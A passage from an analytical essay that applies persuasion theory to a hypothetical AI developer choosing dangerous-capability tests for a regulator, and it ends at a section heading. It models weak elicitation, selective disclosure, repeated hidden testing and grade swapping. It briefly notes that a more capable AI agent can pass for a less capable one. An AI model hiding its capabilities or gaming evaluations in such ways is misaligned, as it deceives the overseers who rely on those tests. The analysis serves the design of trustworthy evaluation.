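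The regulator again starts with a probability of 0.3 that Larkfield's model is safe and approves at 0.5 or above. The best test for a bound Larkfield passed every safe model and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. Suppose the regulator expects this test and Larkfield already knows its model is unsafe. If Larkfield proposed a more lenient test, the regulator could take the change as a sign that the model is unsafe and refuse approval. So Larkfield proposes the expected test and has a 43 percent chance of passing. If Larkfield knows its model is safe, it is certain to pass the expected test and has no reason to propose another. Both kinds of developer choose the same test, so the regulator can't tell them apart by their choice.

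Perez-Richet proves that one can always describe the outcome of his model as both types of developer choosing the same test. If a safe developer chose a different test that an unsafe model could pass, the unsafe developer would copy it. The only exception is a perfectly accurate test, where copying changes nothing because the unsafe model fails.

If a perfectly accurate test exists, a safe developer can always insist on it, so safe models are certain to be approved in any stable outcome. Unsafe models may still pass at any rate from zero to 3 in 7, depending on which test the regulator has come to expect. The safe developer could expose the unsafe one but gains nothing by it, because its own approval is already certain. If the safe developer also cares, even slightly, how confident the regulator is afterwards, it insists on the accurate test, and the unsafe developer can no longer conceal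 that its model is unsafe.

Skreta and Koessler (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, analyse what happens when the good type has more to gain. In one of their examples, with the numbers changed to fit Larkfield, the regulator can grant two kinds of approval. A limited licence is worth 2 to Larkfield, and the regulator grants it if the probability of safety is at least 0.5. A broad licence is worth 3 and requires a probability of at least 0.8. If Larkfield had to choose its test before knowing anything about the model, it would pick the same lenient test as before and get 60 limited licences per 100 models.

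If Larkfield knows its model is safe, it won't settle for the lenient test, which gets it only a limited licence when an accurate test would get it a broad one. Once a safe developer asks for a different test, the regulator can infer that anyone still asking for the lenient one has an unsafe model. An unsafe developer then has to ask for the same stricter test as a safe one. That test can pass at most 3 of every 28 unsafe models if the probability that a passing model is safe is to stay at least 0.8.

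| Per 100 models | Licences granted | Of which to unsafe models | Larkfield's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test chosen before Larkfield knows anything | 60 limited | 30 | 1.2 |
| Best test that a safe Larkfield will still accept | 37.5 broad | 7.5 | 1.125 |
| Perfectly accurate test | 30 broad | 0 | 0.9 |

Larkfield's private knowledge lowers its average payoff in this example and makes the test more informative. The effect grows when the regulator's response is more finely graded. With ten evenly spaced levels of permission, the highest requiring a probability of 0.9, fewer than 5 percent of unsafe models can share the safe developer's result. If each further level were worth less to Larkfield than the one before, Larkfield would have picked a test that revealed nothing if it had chosen in advance. A regulator that can only say yes or no therefore makes hiding easier, because a safe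 developer gains nothing by proving more than the minimum.

The audience doesn't always benefit when the designer knows the truth before choosing the test. Skreta and Koessler also describe a sender who wants the receiver to choose wrongly whatever the truth is. He would reveal something if he had to commit to a test before learning the truth, but he reveals nothing if he chooses the test afterward.

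Larkfield may have only a suspicion about whether its model is safe. Suppose its early trials either show that the model is unsafe or leave Larkfield somewhat more confident of its safety than the regulator is. By Skreta and Koessler's reasoning, Larkfield can still choose the lenient test as long as good news leaves it no more than 50 percent confident that the model is safe. Above that, a developer with good news can do better with a more informative test. Their calculation assumes that the test's result can depend on Larkfield's private trials as well as on the model's actual safety. A real test can't use what the staff have noticed unless they disclose it.

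### When no test can prove safety

The argument so far assumes that a safe developer can distinguish itself from other developers because some test would prove its model safe. No such test exists for dangerous capabilities, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation.

Perez-Richet finds that if no available test can ever prove that a sender is the good type (here, a safe developer), any available test can become the accepted one. Suppose the regulator expects a question-and-answer test and treats every other proposal as a sign of an unsafe model. Offering a more demanding laboratory study would then make even a safe developer look worse, so nobody offers one. An arrangement in which the regulator expects the laboratory study and distrusts the question-and-answer test is just as stable. Perez-Richet considers some of these outcomes unreasonable. He shows that three restrictions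 on what the receiver (here, the regulator) may infer from an unexpected choice all select the test that is best for the good type, although another standard restriction can select a different one.

A developer with a safe model may prefer an uninformative test. Suppose the regulator initially believes there is a 0.6 probability that Larkfield's model is safe. Test scores average +1 for safe models and −1 for unsafe ones, with normally distributed noise, and Larkfield can choose any test whose noise has a standard deviation between 1 and 5. The noisiest test barely changes the regulator's opinion, and a safe model wins approval 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.5 percent under the most precise test. If its model is safe, Larkfield therefore prefers the noisiest test, under which 79 percent of unsafe models also win approval.

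Suppose a slightly better test appears, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A safe model passes it 90.2 percent of the time, so the safe Larkfield switches to it, and the share of unsafe models that pass drops from 79 to 18 percent. Perez-Richet points out that a small technical improvement, or a rule that raises the minimum precision, can cause such a jump from the least informative test to the most informative. A regulator that sees developers choosing poor tests therefore can't conclude that they all have something to hide.

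### Testing weakly

All of this reasoning holds only if the regulator can see which test Larkfield chose. But outsiders usually can't see how much effort went into elicitation, so Larkfield can announce a demanding test and then put little effort into running it.

Suppose that a high score would force Larkfield to add safeguards that cost it 100. Full elicitation finds the dangerous ability in 90 percent of the models that have it, weak elicitation in 30 percent, and harmless models always score low. If Larkfield thinks that its model has the ability with probability *c*, testing weakly saves it an average of

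*c* × (0.9 − 0.3) × 100 = 60*c*.

The developers with the most reason to test hard also gain the most from not doing so. A developer that puts the probability at 5 percent saves 3, and one that puts it at 80 percent saves 48.

If liability for the harm done by an unrestricted dangerous model would cost Larkfield *L* on average, its gain from weak testing becomes 60*c* × (1 − *L*/100). The gain turns into a loss once *L* exceeds 100, however strongly Larkfield suspects the model. Liability can remove the incentive, but only if the harm can be traced to the model and the developer is still able to pay. Weak testing also saves staff time, so even a developer that suspects nothing has some reason to do it. A suspicious developer can therefore offer an innocent explanation if somebody notices how small the testing team was.

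Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, treats a related problem in which the AI system itself may hide information. Drawing on earlier work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, he assumes that a more capable agent can pass for a less capable one, but not necessarily the reverse. The same asymmetry applies to a developer presenting its model. Larkfield can make a strong model look weak by testing it badly, but it would struggle to make a weak model complete laboratory tasks that are beyond it. A high score is therefore much more convincing than a low one, which is unfortunate because a low score is the result that would reassure people.

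The rest of Tian's model applies less well to Larkfield. In the model, the monitor is committed to its rules, and the power of the monitoring technology is given. Larkfield chooses how powerful its testing will be, and the temptation arises when it makes that choice.

Suppose outsiders believe that 20 percent of models have the dangerous ability. After a low score, they should put the probability that a model has it at 2.4 percent if the test was fully elicited and 15 percent if it was weak. If they can't tell which test was run and expect developers to choose the weak one because it takes less work, they will assign 15 percent to every model with a low score. A developer that ran the fully elicited test then gets no credit for it, which gives developers another reason to run the weak one.

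Commercial interest sometimes favors full elicitation. Customers pay for capable models, so Larkfield will elicit as fully as it can when it measures scientific reasoning for its sales material. Outsiders can compare those results with the results of its laboratory study. A model that answers advanced biology questions very well but barely helps novices in the laboratory may lack practical knowledge. Still, the gap gives a regulator grounds to ask how many people worked on the laboratory study, and for how long.

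## Raters whose grades are public but whose grading is not

Outsiders who can't see how a developer tested one model may still learn something if the developer has graded many models. Many universities publish how many students got each grade, and anyone can count how many bonds a credit rating agency has put in its top class. These totals don't show how the rater chose the grade for each student or bond. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies how far outsiders can trust a rater when the totals are all they can check.

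In their model, a sender announces a rule for grading cases but can then grade however she likes, as long as the share of cases with each grade stays as announced. A university that promised a certain share of As can't give everybody an A, because people would notice, but it could give the As to the wrong students. The grading rule is credible if no such regrading would leave the sender better off, given how receivers respond to each grade. Such regrading resembles a safe deviation in Akbarpour and Li's auctions, except that here the outsiders see totals instead of their own bids and payments.

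### Swapping cars and swapping students

A used-car dealer has 100 cars, 30 good and 70 bad. The price is fixed, and buyers will take a car only if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. These are the same numbers as in the example of Larkfield and the regulator, so the best test for a dealer who is bound to it is also the same. All 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones pass, and buyers take all 60.

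The dealer earns 2 from any sale. An unsold good car is worth 1 to her, and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. She therefore earns 1.2 per car under the announced test. But buyers see only that 60 cars passed and 40 failed, so she can fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead. She still sells 60 cars but keeps the 30 good ones, which raises her payoff to 1.5 per car.

Buyers can foresee this, so they won't trust a pass. Lin and Liu show that no other grading rule would help. If buyers accepted cars with some grade, that grade would have to include good cars. Since most cars are bad, a grade that buyers rejected would have to include bad ones. The dealer would gain 1 each time she swapped a good car from the accepted grade with a bad car from the rejected one. Even a perfectly accurate test fails for this reason. The dealer sells nothing and earns 0.3 per car, a quarter of what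 she could have earned by binding herself.

A school with 30 able students and 70 weaker ones faces an employer who hires anyone at least 50 percent likely to be able. The school earns 2 when an able student finds a job, 1 when a weaker student does and nothing otherwise. Its best test is again the one that passes all the able students and 30 of the weaker ones. If it failed the able students and passed 60 weaker ones, it would place as many students but earn less. So the school keeps to its rule even though nobody watches it grade.

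| | Gain from passing a good case | Gain from passing a bad case | Payoff per case, announced rule | Payoff per case after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| School | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

### The general test

Write *u*(*θ*, *a*) for the sender's payoff when the truth about a case is *θ* and the receiver's response is *a*. Take any list of pairs (*θ*₁, *a*₁), …, (*θₙ*, *aₙ*) that occur under the announced rule. Now give each case the response that belonged to the next one on the list, and give the last case the response that belonged to the first. The rule is credible if and only if no rotation of this kind raises the sender's total payoff:

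Σ *u*(*θᵢ*, *aᵢ*) ≥ Σ *u*(*θᵢ*, *aᵢ*₊₁), where *aₙ*₊₁ = *a*₁.

Mathematicians call this condition cyclical monotonicity. A rotation leaves the totals unchanged, so outsiders can't detect it. Any other regrading that keeps the totals fixed is a combination of rotations, or very close to one, so checking rotations is enough. For the dealer, take one good car that sells and one bad car that doesn't. The left side is 2 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 2, so her rule fails. For the school, the left side is 2 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 1, so its rule passes. With three or more grades, we also have to check longer rotations, because rotating three cases can benefit the rater even when no exchange of two does.

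If the sender's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends only on the truth and another that depends only on the response, the two sides are always equal, so every grading rule that receivers are willing to act on is credible. Any sender who doesn't care about the truth has a payoff of this kind. Larkfield wanted approval whether or not its model was safe, so in theory it could get its 60 approvals per 100 models just by publishing its pass rate.

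The result is fragile for a developer, though. Larkfield neither gains nor loses by exchanging a safe model for an unsafe one. It could pass 60 randomly chosen models, report the same pass rate and save the cost of testing. The formula includes only what the sender gets from the receiver's responses, so when its two sides are equal, even a small saving elsewhere makes cheating worthwhile.

### Is a developer more like the dealer or the school?

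When the only choice is between release and no release, the condition becomes very simple. Let *G* be what the developer gains by releasing a model instead of holding it back. Passing an unsafe model in place of a safe one changes the developer's total by

*G*(unsafe) − *G*(safe).

If this is negative, the developer is like the school, and outsiders who can see a reliable pass rate don't need to watch the grading. If it is positive, the developer is like the dealer.

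Liability and the fear of scandal make releasing an unsafe model less attractive, but a model that knows enough biology to help a novice build a weapon may also be better at the scientific work that customers pay for. Suppose releasing a harmless model is worth 10 to Larkfield and releasing a dangerous one is worth 14 before liability. Larkfield would prefer its dangerous models to get the passes, unless it expected to pay more than 4 in damages for each. It could arrange this by hiring patient attackers to test the safeguards on its harmless models and hurried attackers to test those on its dangerous models.

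The dealer could solve her problem in a similar way by offering a warranty. If every bad car she sold cost her at least 1 in repairs, she would no longer gain from the swap. Lin and Liu suggest that this is why schools can grade their own students while car dealers rely on warranties and outside certification.

Letting the price vary doesn't solve the dealer's problem. Suppose she has two cars, worth 0.2 and 0.8 to her, and buyers would pay 0.3 and 0.9 if they knew which was which. With honest labels, she sells both for a total of 1.2. If she swaps the labels, she sells the bad car for 0.9, refuses 0.3 for the good one and keeps it, for a total value of 1.7. Lin and Liu prove that in markets like this, no disclosure the seller can credibly make earns her more than saying nothing, even though she would choose to reveal everything if she could bind herself.

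Even a sender whose interests run in the same direction as the receiver's can lose the benefit of persuasion when there are more than two responses. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, the receiver has four possible responses, and the sender wants only the middle two. To get both, she needs two grades that each mix good and bad cases. But once the receiver trusted those grades, she would gain by moving good cases into the upper grade and bad ones into the lower. This would make her grading more accurate, and a receiver who expected it would respond more strongly than she wants. A sender bound to her grading procedure earns about 0.84, while one who can rearrange cases earns no more than the 0.80 she would get by revealing nothing.

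### A firm with five models a year

These results hold when the number of cases is very large. Lin and Liu also study a sender who grades *N* cases drawn at random and must give out a fixed number of each grade, however the cases turn out. They prove that the results for large populations are a good approximation when *N* is large. One can use the regulator's numbers to work out what happens when *N* is small.

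Suppose Larkfield is like the school and always gives passes to safe models first. It makes five models a year, each with a 0.3 chance of being safe, and announces that exactly three will pass. In 17 percent of years none is safe, so three unsafe models pass. Averaged over all years, a model that passes is safe with probability 0.489, which is below the regulator's threshold of 0.5. The regulator therefore approves nothing, although Larkfield has graded as honestly as the quota allowed. To get any model approved, Larkfield would have to cut the quota to two. With 100 models it could pass 59, almost the full 60 percent. With only one model, a quota makes the model either always pass or always fail, so the regulator learns nothing from the grade.

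Larkfield could instead let the number of passes vary with the results. The announced test would then pass 60 percent of models on average, but the regulator would find it hard to tell cheating from luck. If Larkfield passed all five models regardless of their results, it could point out that an honest developer would also pass all five in about one year in 13. With three models the chance is 22 percent, and with 20 it is about 1 in 27,000, which is too unlikely for anyone to believe.

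In theory, receivers hold the sender to her announced totals by treating all her grades as worthless if the actual totals differ. A regulator could hardly do that to a developer because, by luck, more of its models passed one year than it had announced. Published pass rates are therefore more useful when a company grades thousands of similar items, such as versions of a model that customers have fine-tuned, than when it grades a few major releases.

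Outsiders can also wait to see whether past grades were accurate. In *Persuasion for the long run*, Best and Quigley study a sender who cares about her public record and deals with each receiver only once. If receivers can see all the past feedback, keeping her honest often requires wasteful punishments, even when they can check her accuracy perfectly. If the record contains only coarse summary statistics, as is common online, she can get the same payoff as if she could commit in advance, without that waste. Either way, the truth about past cases has to come out. Investors find out when a bond defaults, but if nobody tries to build a weapon with a model, outsiders may never learn that it could have helped.

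### An evaluator who is sometimes overruled

Lin and Liu's sender can always tamper with the grades but has to keep the totals fixed. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) considers a sender who can write whatever she likes, but only some of the time. The set-up resembles the laboratory game in which senders could secretly revise their rule, except that an institution under the sender's control issues the report. The institution follows the announced rule with probability χ, and otherwise the sender chooses the report. The receiver knows χ but can't tell whether a given report came from the rule or the sender.

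In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible in her country and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. The firm initially thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad.

| Firm's investment | Profit in a good economy | Profit in a bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small (1) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| None (0) | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes the large investment if it thinks the economy is good with probability at least 0.75, the small investment if that probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, and no investment if it is below 0.25.

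If the bank is fully independent, the leader does best with a fairly vague rule. The bank reports "good" three times in four when the economy is good and one time in four when it is bad. After a good report, the firm raises its probability of a good economy to 0.75 and invests 2. After a bad report, it lowers that probability to 0.25, just enough for it to invest 1. Average investment is 1.5. The firm's expected profit is 0.25, no more than it would earn without any report.

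Now let χ be 2/3. Whenever the leader writes the report herself, she writes "good". Under the vague rule, a good report would then raise the firm's probability only to 0.625, so the firm would never make the large investment. The leader does better by telling the bank to report the exact truth. A good report now appears in every good economy and, because of her interference, in a third of the bad ones. After reading it, the firm puts the probability of a good economy at

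1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75,

and invests 2. After a bad report it knows that the economy is bad and invests nothing. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. The firm has gained from dealing with a less trustworthy bank.

If χ drops a little further, to 0.65, a good report appears in 35 percent of bad economies, and seeing one raises the firm's probability of a good economy to only 0.74. The leader can't make up for this with a stricter rule, because the bank already reports the exact truth whenever it can. The firm no longer makes the large investment, and the best the leader can get is 1.

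| χ | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the sudden drop a collapse of trust. They prove that one happens for some prior and some value of χ unless the sender and receiver have no conflict, meaning that the sender would always get her favourite response if the receiver knew the truth. A collapse almost never happens right next to χ = 1, so a sender whose χ is just below 1 loses little. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin show that this usually remains true even if the receiver resolves ties against the sender. For example, Larkfield could let 29 unsafe models through instead of 30, which would put the regulator slightly above its threshold and lose Larkfield only one approval per 100 models.

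How much the receiver gains from a less credible sender depends on what a trusted sender would leave out. With an independent bank, a bad report still left a one in four chance that the economy was good, which kept the firm investing a little. A less credible leader can't maintain that uncertainty and sometimes has to admit that the economy is certainly bad. In Larkfield's original example, a model that fails is already certain to be unsafe, so Larkfield has nothing more to admit. Lower credibility therefore never helps that regulator, but it might help one that could also grant limited licences.

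The laboratory game is a version of this model with two possible truths and two responses. In theory, stronger commitment should make messages more informative when senders can lie, but less informative when they can only withhold evidence, because unravelling would otherwise lead them to disclose everything. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) found that subjects broadly behaved this way. But some senders showed what the paper calls commitment blindness, revealing too much when their messages were verifiable and too little when they weren't. Verifiable evidence may therefore be more useful in practice than the theory predicts.

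The model is difficult to apply to an AI company because the receiver has to know χ. A developer's in-house evaluation team is independent to some degree, but nobody can measure that degree to two decimal places. In the central bank example, whether the firm ever makes a large investment depends on whether χ is 0.67 or 0.65.

The chance of interference may also depend on what the test shows. An earlier version of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2019) includes a setting with a public audience in which the sender especially wants her report to be safe from her own influence when the news is bad. To see why, suppose the central bank is always independent in a good economy but only half the time in a bad one, so that χ averages 0.75. Even if the bank's rule is to report the exact truth, a good report appears in half of all bad economies. After reading one, the firm puts the probability of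 a good economy at 0.67 and invests only 1. If χ were 0.75 in both good and bad economies, the leader would get 1.5.

Interference would do no damage when the economy is good, because the leader would write "good" and that would be true. Likewise, nobody at Larkfield has a reason to pressure the evaluation team when a model passes comfortably. If most of Larkfield's models have passed, a long record without interference is weak evidence of how the team would be treated after a bad result.

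## A public test followed by private ones

A developer can mislead outsiders without interfering with its evaluation team. Suppose an outside firm runs Larkfield's announced test and publishes the result, good or bad. Larkfield still has the model and its own computers, so it can run more tests afterwards and show the regulator only the results that help. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse this situation in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. Their example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run further, unregistered ones once a drug is on sale.

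In the model, the sender chooses a first test, and everyone sees its design and result. The sender then privately learns its testing capacity, the number of further tests it can run. It may run up to that many, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last, and it shows the receiver whichever results it likes but can't fake any. The receiver sees the exact design of every test the sender shows and nothing about the others.

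### The temptation after a pass

In an example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver has three possible responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. For Larkfield, these can again be a refusal, a limited licence and a broad licence, but with lower thresholds. The regulator grants the limited licence if it puts the probability that the model is safe at 1/3 or more, and the broad one at 2/3 or more. Its initial estimate is 0.3, as before.

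Of every 100 models, 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe. If Larkfield could run no further tests, its best public test would pass all the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones. A model that passed would then be safe with probability 30/90, just enough for a limited licence. Larkfield would get 90 limited licences per 100 models, and its average payoff of 1.8 is its commitment payoff. A perfectly accurate test would still earn it 0.9.

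Suppose the model has passed and Larkfield can secretly run one more test, which shows for certain whether the model is safe. If it is safe, Larkfield shows the result and gets the broad licence, worth 3 instead of 2. If it is unsafe, Larkfield says nothing and keeps the limited licence. Larkfield can't lose by running this test. Over 100 models it would earn 30 × 3 + 60 × 2 = 210 instead of 180, if the regulator still trusted a pass that came with no further evidence.

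If half of all developers can run the extra test, they will prove that 15 of the 30 safe models are safe. That leaves 75 models with a pass and no further evidence, of which only 15 are safe. The regulator therefore puts the probability that each of these is safe at 0.2 and refuses them all, including those whose developers could not run the extra test.

Dai and colleagues call the belief that caused this trouble non-credible. A belief is credible if, whichever of the remaining possibilities is true, the sender does at least as well under that belief as it would by proving the truth. In the example, every probability strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible, because Larkfield would gain by proving its model safe if it is safe. At 0, a safe model has been ruled out, so Larkfield has no safety to prove, and from 2/3 upwards it already has the broad licence.

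Larkfield didn't face this temptation when the regulator could only approve or refuse, with a threshold of 0.5, because a pass got it everything it wanted and further good news was worthless. It can therefore still get the commitment payoff of 60 approvals per 100 models, whatever the regulator believes about its capacity. Finer grades of permission made an informed developer choose a more revealing test, but they also give a developer a reason to keep testing in secret.

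Even a yes-or-no regulator may face this problem in practice. The ideal test never fails a safe model, so a fail proves that the model is unsafe. A real test sometimes fails safe models. If a failed model still had a 10 percent chance of being safe, the regulator's belief in that 10 percent chance would be non-credible, because Larkfield would have every reason to keep testing until it found something that changed the regulator's mind.

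### Showing that nothing is hidden

Secret testing does no harm if the regulator knows exactly how much of it is possible. Suppose everybody knows that Larkfield has time for three more tests before release. It can run three tests that carry no information about the model, such as coin tosses, and show all three results. It then has no tests left to hide, so the regulator can interpret the public result without allowing for hidden ones. Dai and colleagues prove that when the capacity is known, the sender gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

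If the regulator is unsure how many tests a developer can run, not every developer can give this proof. A developer that can't run another test has no coin toss to show, so the regulator can't distinguish it from one that ran a test and hid the result. Dai and colleagues give a formula for the loss when a developer can run one further test or none. With the numbers from the licence example, the formula gives the following:

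| Share of developers able to run a further test | Highest average payoff in any equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 |
| 10% | 1.76 |
| 50% | 1.58 |
| 67% | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.71 |
| 100% | 1.80 |

When the share is 90 percent, the developers with a spare test use it on a coin toss and get limited licences. The regulator gives the others a limited licence only half the time, so a pass with nothing added is worth 1 on average. At that value, the most profitable secret test, which would win a broad licence half the time, is worth an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the coin toss. If a pass with nothing added were worth more, the developers with a spare test would switch to the secret test. The regulator's suspicion therefore hurts only the developers that had no chance to hide anything.

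When the share is 50 percent, Larkfield does better by making the public test stricter, so that it passes 37.5 unsafe models per 100 instead of 60. Developers with a spare test use it and show the result if it is good. This produces 22.5 broad licences and 45 limited ones. The number of unsafe models with a licence falls from 60 to 37.5, but 7.5 of these now have a broad licence, where none did before. On balance the regulator gains, because it was previously only just willing to license any model and now has good reason to license a third of those that pass.

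Larkfield loses at most 0.3 in this example, a third of the difference between its commitment payoff and what it would earn from a perfectly accurate test. With other payoffs and thresholds, the loss can be almost all of that difference.

A real developer's capacity could take many values, and the general results cover that case. They are simplest when the sender always wants a higher response and better news always moves the receiver towards one. Then the sender can reach its commitment payoff under every belief about its capacity if, and only if, its best public test leaves no non-credible belief. If the test does leave one, then for some beliefs about capacity, every equilibrium gives the sender less than its commitment payoff by at least a fixed amount.

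The proof works by comparing developers with different capacities. A developer able to run five tests can copy whatever a developer with four does, then use the fifth to learn the truth and show it only if it helps. Suppose that developers in the licence example earned close to 1.8 on average. For each capacity that is reasonably common, a safe model would then have to end up with a limited licence more than half the time. The extra test would turn those into broad licences, which adds at least

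½ × 0.3 × (3 − 2) = 0.15

to the payoff at each step up in capacity. With 21 reasonably common capacities, the most capable developer would have to earn at least 3 more than the least capable one. But payoffs in the example only run from 0 to 3 and nobody can average 3, so the assumption must be false. The argument fails if one capacity is overwhelmingly likely, and in that case an equilibrium close to the commitment payoff does exist.

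Larkfield can end up in a much worse equilibrium whenever the regulator can't put an upper limit on the number of hidden tests. In this equilibrium, the regulator treats every model as unsafe unless Larkfield has proved it safe, so Larkfield announces a perfectly accurate test and earns 0.9. This can happen even if the regulator is almost certain of Larkfield's capacity. It is the best outcome for outsiders, but it requires a perfectly accurate test.

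### Repeating a test until it passes

Arieli and Stewart reach a conclusion more favorable to the sender. In their model, the sender runs all its tests in private, with no public test first, and the receiver knows only how likely each capacity is. The sender can often still reach its commitment payoff, because the receiver can allow for repeated testing in advance.

In the paper's first example, a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad and will adopt it if the probability that it is good is at least 0.75. A maker bound to a single test would choose one that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. But makers differ in how many tests they can run. Half can run only one, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on.

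The maker uses a stricter test that passes every good product but only 20 percent of bad ones. She repeats it as often as she can and shows the buyer a pass if she gets one.

| Number of runs | Share of makers | Bad products that get at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 49% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 59% |
| 5 or more | 6.25% | 73% on average |
| All makers | 100% | 33% |

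A pass on this test, taken at face value, would mean the product is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. The buyer knows that makers repeat the test, so he uses the bottom row of the table to calculate a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.167) = 0.75. He adopts the product, and the maker sells exactly as often as if she had been bound to the single, more lenient test.

The same method works for Larkfield and the yes-or-no regulator. If Larkfield were bound to a single run, its test would pass 43 percent of unsafe models. If the regulator suspects an average of two runs per developer, as in the table, the test must pass only 27 percent of unsafe models on each run. With an average of ten runs and the same kind of distribution, it must pass only 7 percent. A developer suspected of repeating its tests can therefore keep people's trust by announcing a harder test.

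The buyer still discounts a pass to 0.75 when the maker could run the test only once, even though she sells fewer bad products than her rivals do. The discount is also accurate only if the buyer correctly estimates how often makers repeat the test. If he assumes an average of two runs and the true average is ten, 71 percent of bad products pass, and a product he adopts is good with probability 0.58 rather than the 0.75 he expects.

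The calculation assumes that the runs are independent given the product's actual quality, so a bad product has the same 20 percent chance each time. Repeating Larkfield's laboratory study with new novices would come close to this if the results varied mainly because some novices are more skilled than others. But if the model scored low because nobody had found the right prompts, it would score low again on the second run. Larkfield would then gain little by repeating the study, though it could still gain a lot by trying many different tests.

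### Why the two papers disagree

The public first test explains little of the difference. Dai and colleagues note that all their results except the one about a nearly certain capacity also hold without a public test, as long as the sender can always run at least one private test. Arieli and Stewart have the sender choose all her tests at once, but they show that their main results still hold if she chooses them one at a time.

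The disagreement is mostly about what a receiver may believe when something unexpected happens. In the licence example, Larkfield has a pass, a limited licence and a spare test that could prove the model safe. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the regulator can respond to any unexpected evidence, even conclusive proof of safety, by deciding that the model is unsafe. If Larkfield expects that response, it has no reason to run the extra test, and it still gets the commitment payoff of 1.8. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to believe a proof when it sees one, so Larkfield is again tempted to run the extra test.

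Arieli and Stewart also show that if they adopt this requirement, their result needs an extra condition. When the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's response, that condition is equivalent to the best test leaving only credible beliefs. So the two papers largely agree about what follows from each assumption.

It is less clear which assumption suits AI testing. Arieli and Stewart point out that the requirement matters only if some test can rule out a possibility completely. If every test leaves a little doubt, as tests for dangerous capabilities do, the regulator may dismiss any unexpected result without contradicting the evidence. It could suppose that Larkfield was also hiding a bad result. That suspicion is reasonable if Larkfield has a huge computing budget and nobody had heard of the test before, but much less so if Larkfield clearly had time for only one more test and the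 result was overwhelming.

Repeated testing can be harmless even under the stricter requirement. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Dai and colleagues keep the three responses but raise the starting probability to 0.5. A bound sender would then choose a test that leads to a limited licence half the time and a broad one otherwise, for an average of 2.5. Suppose a third of developers can run no private test, a third can run one, a sixth two, a twelfth three, and so on. Those that can test use a test that passes all safe models and a third of unsafe ones, and repeat it until they get a pass or run out of tests. The regulator's probability that the model is safe is 2/3 if the developer shows a pass and 1/3 if it doesn't, the same as under the binding test. A pass already earns the broad licence, so a developer would gain nothing more from conclusive proof of safety.

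This works only because a developer that stays silent still gets a limited licence, and some safe models would have got no more than that anyway. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender who cares only about the response can reach the commitment payoff as long as the chance of being unable to test is no greater than a certain limit. That limit is the share of safe models or the share of unsafe models, whichever is smaller, that would receive the least favourable response the binding test ever leads to. In this example, a third of safe models and two-thirds of unsafe ones would get the limited licence, so the limit is one third, which is exactly the share of developers that can't test.

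In the product example the limit is zero, because the binding test never leaves a good product unsold. A maker who couldn't run any test has to stay silent, and some of those makers have good products. For them to make a sale, the buyer would have to adopt after silence, but then every maker with a bad product would stay silent too. Dye described this doubt about whether a silent manager has anything to release.

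Arieli and Stewart's result requires that a refusal be unwelcome, but some refusals are welcome. A seller may, like the used-car dealer, prefer to keep her good items. Suppose an unsold item is worth 1 to her, while selling a good one brings 0.7 and selling a bad one brings 1.7. A buyer's refusal then leaves her better off when the item is good. If she has a spare test, she can use it to learn the truth and then show nothing when the item is good, so the binding outcome can't be sustained. Few AI developers would prefer to withhold a safe model, so this exception probably matters less for them.

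### Tests that outsiders can count

A developer doesn't have to make its announced test stricter if outsiders can count its tests. How easily they can count them depends on the kind of test. A laboratory study that takes eight weeks and dozens of novices is hard to repeat many times between the end of training and the release, so the regulator can estimate a fairly low maximum for the number of hidden studies. A question-and-answer test may take an afternoon, and nobody outside Larkfield could tell whether the company ran it once or 500 times.

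The cost of further tests matters for the same reason. Dai and colleagues show that their main results still hold if each further test costs the sender a small amount. In the licence example, the best secret test after a pass is worth 0.5 to Larkfield on average, because it has an even chance of turning a limited licence into a broad one. If a further test cost more than that, Larkfield wouldn't run it, and the regulator would have no reason to suspect that it had.

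Larkfield could also number its tests, so that a missing result would leave a visible gap. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) analyses a sender with this kind of record. If the sender shows the result of one test, he must show all the earlier ones too, but he can't prove that he ran no tests after the last one he showed. Larkfield could get a good result on its first test, run three more that went badly, and hand over only the first result. So the regulator also needs to know how many tests Larkfield ran in total.

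Counting helps only if each entry in the record is what it appears to be. Dai and colleagues, like Arieli and Stewart, assume that the sender can't fake results and that the receiver sees exactly which test produced each result it is shown. But Larkfield's regulator can't see what elicitation produced a score. If Larkfield had time for exactly three further tests, it could run all three with weak elicitation, show all three low scores and appear to have hidden nothing.

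## Trial registers and a chatbot leaderboard: hidden tests in practice

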